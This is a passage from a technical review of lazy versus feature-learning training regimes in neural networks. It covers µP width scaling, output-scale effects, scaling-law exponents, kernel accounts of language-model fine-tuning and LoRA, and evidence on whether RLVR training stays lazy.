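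Under µP, networks keep learning features however wide they are. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether the infinite-width version of µP describes networks of practical size. Residual networks 128 channels wide behaved almost like wider ones throughout a full pass over CIFAR-5m. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, and about 4,000 for transformers trained for one pass over the text dataset Wikitext-103. (GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.) Sufficiently wide networks agreed in their losses, their predictions on individual test inputs, their feature kernels and their attention matrices. On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wider ones later in training, and averaging several narrow networks did not close the gap.

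In the residual networks, the inputs to the last block's units started with a Gaussian distribution and ended with a clearly different one, which was the same at every large width. This change is better evidence of richness than the agreement across widths, since lazy networks also converge to a limit. The agreement across widths also suggests that measuring the feature kernel of a narrower network is a way to study a very wide one with less compute, at least early in training.

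### How far the output scale matters

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues varied the output scale $\alpha$ of µP networks from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers with plain stochastic gradient descent, using fresh data at each step. At large $\alpha$, even the transformers became lazy, so the transformer architecture does not guarantee rich training.

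The best learning rate depends strongly on $\alpha$. In the lazy regime, the kernel of the scaled output is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the largest stable learning rate is proportional to $\alpha^{-2}$. In the rich regime, the weights must first grow to make up for the small $\alpha$. By the same argument that Geiger and colleagues used for this growth, the kernel of the scaled output then reaches order $\alpha^{2/L}$ in a network with $L$ weight matrices. This suggests a learning rate proportional to $\alpha^{-2/L}$, which the experiments confirmed. With four weight matrices, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the best learning rate about tenfold, so someone who kept the learning rate fixed could wrongly conclude that richer training performs worse.

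There is also a minimum learning rate. To change the activations within $T$ steps at small $\alpha$, it has to be at least of order $1/(\alpha T)$. Combining the two limits gives

$$T\gtrsim\alpha^{-(1-2/L)},$$

so with four weight matrices, a hundredfold reduction in $\alpha$ requires at least about ten times as many steps.

With suitable learning rates and enough training, networks with small $\alpha$ matched or outperformed those with $\alpha=1$. The richest networks did worse in shorter runs, but the difference disappeared with longer training. Yeom and colleagues instead found that an intermediate richness was best on a fixed dataset. The results plausibly differ because fresh data removes the overfitting that comes from repeating examples. The benefits also levelled off, with networks past a certain richness following nearly the same loss curve late in training and ending with similar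 features. Atanasov and colleagues also saw silent alignment of the feature kernel at small $\alpha$.

### When richness changes a scaling law

An earlier section gave the result of Bordelon and colleagues that feature learning makes the loss fall faster with training time on hard tasks but leaves the exponent unchanged on easy ones. They found that it doesn't change the exponent for model size on either. This affects how best to spend a compute budget. On a hard task, the loss is roughly

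$$t^{-\chi}+N^{-a\beta},\qquad \chi_{\text{lazy}}=\beta,\quad \chi_{\text{rich}}=\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of parameters, $\beta$ below 1 describes the task's difficulty, and $a$ is the rate at which the initial kernel's eigenvalues decay. If compute is proportional to $Nt$, it is best to keep the two terms about equal. For $a=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, a hundredfold increase in compute should go as follows:

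| Training | Increase in parameters | Increase in steps | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 4.6-fold | 22-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Rich | 6.3-fold | 16-fold | 6.3-fold |

Rich training therefore favours larger models trained for relatively fewer steps. The formula comes from a simplified linear model, but experiments with fully connected and convolutional networks support its main prediction about hard and easy tasks.

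An exponent that matches kernel theory is therefore not evidence that a network is lazy, because a rich network on an easy task has the same exponent. The order in which a network learns is not evidence of laziness either, because Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, found that rich, fully connected networks learned polynomial functions of CIFAR-5m images in the order that their kernel theory predicted.

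Similar scaling curves can also accompany different kernel behavior. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that larger models and larger datasets improved performance with similar scaling exponents, but model size affected the NTK's trace at the start of training, while dataset size affected how the trace changed. The trace doesn't show whether the kernel's direction has changed. The evidence for rich pretraining in the largest language models therefore comes mostly from smaller networks and the success of µP, rather than from kernel distances measured in the largest models.

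### Why fine-tuning might be lazy

Chizat and colleagues' condition for laziness compares how far the parameters must move to remove the error with how far they can move before the gradients change. A pretrained model that nearly solves a task has little error left, so a small change in the parameters may remove it.

Malladi and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Let $\chi$ now stand for the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. Each training step is roughly proportional to $\chi$, so the linear part of the change in the output is of order $\chi$ and the quadratic part is of order $\chi^2$. If $\chi$ goes to zero as the pretrained model gets wider, the quadratic part becomes negligible relative to the linear part, and fine-tuning is lazy even if pretraining was rich.

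The theorem assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the new task without fine-tuning. The evidence for this assumption was mixed. From the language model RoBERTa-base to the wider RoBERTa-large, the average $\chi$ fell on four of nine tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

Under this assumption, the form of the task also matters. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer, which contains no information about the task if its weights are random. Prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling in a blank, which the model was already trained to do in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, one adds "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible".

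### Tests on 14 language tasks

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of them, kernel regression with the pretrained model's NTK reached at least 90% of the performance of prompt-based fine-tuning. Eight of the 12 also met the paper's criteria for lazy training.

One criterion was that the linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, should recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The accuracies below are for Adam with 64 examples per class:

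| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearised model | Fine-tuned model | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
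| The same, on image captions (SNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

Linearisation described the two sentiment tasks well and the other three poorly. The paper suggests that the prompts for those three were unnatural. For example, joining two sentences with "Maybe" gave ungrammatical text. Some other sentence-pair tasks, such as detecting paraphrases, did meet the criteria, so comparing sentences was not itself the obstacle.

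The other criterion, that the features stay fixed, was very lenient, allowing kernel entries to change by up to 200% on average. When the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, the entries changed by 104% with 64 examples per class, which still counted as fixed. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand and advised readers to look at the underlying numbers.

The kernel came much closer to matching fine-tuning when the model was given a prompt. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, it was 0.5 percentage points behind fine-tuning when both used a prompt, but 7.9 points behind when both used a new output layer. With 16 examples per class, replacing the full prompt with a bare blank widened the gap from 0.7 to 9.8 points. The kernel also classified news topics well, but the best Adam runs on that task were not lazy, perhaps because they used larger learning rates than the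 task required.

Lazy fine-tuning would help to explain why LoRA works. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains a low-rank correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, one initialized randomly and the other at zero, which makes the initial gradients random projections of the full gradients. Such projections nearly preserve inner products if the rank is high enough, so LoRA has almost the same NTK as full fine-tuning.

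Later work has tried to make fine-tuning lazy instead of assuming that it is. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with regularisation and proves an upper bound on the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linearisation. The bound supports kernel predictions for regularised runs, but doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

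Many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model generates answers to problems, an automatic checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new abilities or mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that RLVR is lazy. If so, models would rely on their pretrained features and make little progress on problems those features suit poorly.

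They first tested this on MNIST, where they could control pretraining. They pretrained a classifier on digits with unequal class frequencies, then continued with RLVR, giving a reward of 1 for each correct class. The more unequal the frequencies, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer parameters changed. The alignment between the initial NTK and the labels was also lower on data consisting mainly of rare digits. (The paper calls this measure CKA, but its formula has no centring step.)

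Low initial alignment predicts slow learning if training is lazy, but it can't show that training is lazy, because it describes only the starting kernel. Nguyen and colleagues say that alignment is also closely related to difficulty in language models, but for those models they define difficulty by the model's accuracy and present no alignment measurements.

Their evidence for laziness in language models comes from other measures. The main one is the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearisation, which is zero when the two are identical. They computed it for publicly released models:

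| Starting model | Training | KL divergence from linearisation | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised | 12.7 | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 17.9 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |

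The difference in divergence is very large, even between the two models that started from Qwen3-8B-Base. But the runs also differed in their data and training settings, so the type of training may not be the only cause. The table also doesn't give the original model's divergence from the fine-tuned one as a baseline. If RLVR barely changed a model's predictions, that divergence would be small too, and the linearisation's low divergence would be only weak evidence of lazy training. The share of unchanged parameters is a less consistent sign, since the supervised 8B model changed a smaller share than either of the 1.5B RLVR models.

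The kernel measurements are more direct. On 256 examples, the NTK entries of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, calculated only for its feedforward layers, changed little under RLVR and much more under supervised fine-tuning. Hidden activations also changed less in the RLVR models. These results are good evidence that the RLVR runs stayed close to lazy relative to their starting models, although Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

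It is much less clear whether laziness *causes* the slow progress on hard problems, because the training method offers a simpler explanation. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing from the reward if all of them are wrong. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 85% of cases, so most groups of answers give no reward signal, regardless of the kernel. This would also explain the smaller gradients they measured on hard problems. Sampling more answers to the hard problems, until they gave a useful signal as often as the easy ones, would test this explanation.

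They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard mathematics problems and counted how many test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. After 512 steps, the share had risen by 1.1 and 0.2 percentage points on two benchmarks and fallen by 0.9 on a third. Without repeated runs, such small differences are weak evidence of new abilities. In training up to 2,048 steps, the model stopped solving some easy problems but solved more of the problems that the starting model had never solved. Its linearisation also became less accurate. This fits a gradual move out of the lazy regime, though the timing alone can't show that the change in features caused the gains.

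### Lazy relative to what?

The fixed kernel in lazy fine-tuning contains everything that pretraining put there, whereas the kernel in lazy training from random weights contains no information about the data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran demonstrate this directly in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They took the NTKs of networks trained on between 500 and about a million images, and fitted each kernel to 500 images. This second step was always lazy, but its results kept improving as the amount of data used to train the networks increased.

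The diagonal model from the earlier two-input example makes the choice of reference point concrete. With a starting scale of 0.1, pretraining on the labels 1 and 0 changed the kernel's two diagonal entries from 0.08 and 0.08 to 4.00 and 0.08. Now fine-tune the model on one of two new tasks:

| Fine-tuning | Final kernel entries | Alignment with the random start | Alignment with the pretrained kernel |
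|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 and 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| First label changes from 1 to 1.1 | 4.40 and 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Second label changes from 0 to 1 | 4.00 and 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Judged by the kernel's direction, the first task is lazy relative to the pretrained kernel and rich relative to the random one. The second task is rich relative to the pretrained kernel and lazy relative to the random one, because the new entry makes the kernel proportional to its random start again, though 50 times as large. Comparing with the pretrained kernel shows what fine-tuning changed, while comparing with the random one shows the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning.

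Pretraining also makes the first input's error shrink 50 times as fast as the second's at the start of fine-tuning. This is the kind of bias Nguyen and colleagues mean, and a model can overcome it by changing its kernel, as happens in the second task.

But a model can sometimes learn something new without changing its kernel. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base was almost at chance on QNLI, with 51.2% accuracy. Kernel regression with its fixed, pretrained NTK raised this to 67.3% using 64 examples per class, compared with 72.8% for ordinary fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent. So even if RLVR is lazy, it could still improve a model on tasks it does badly.
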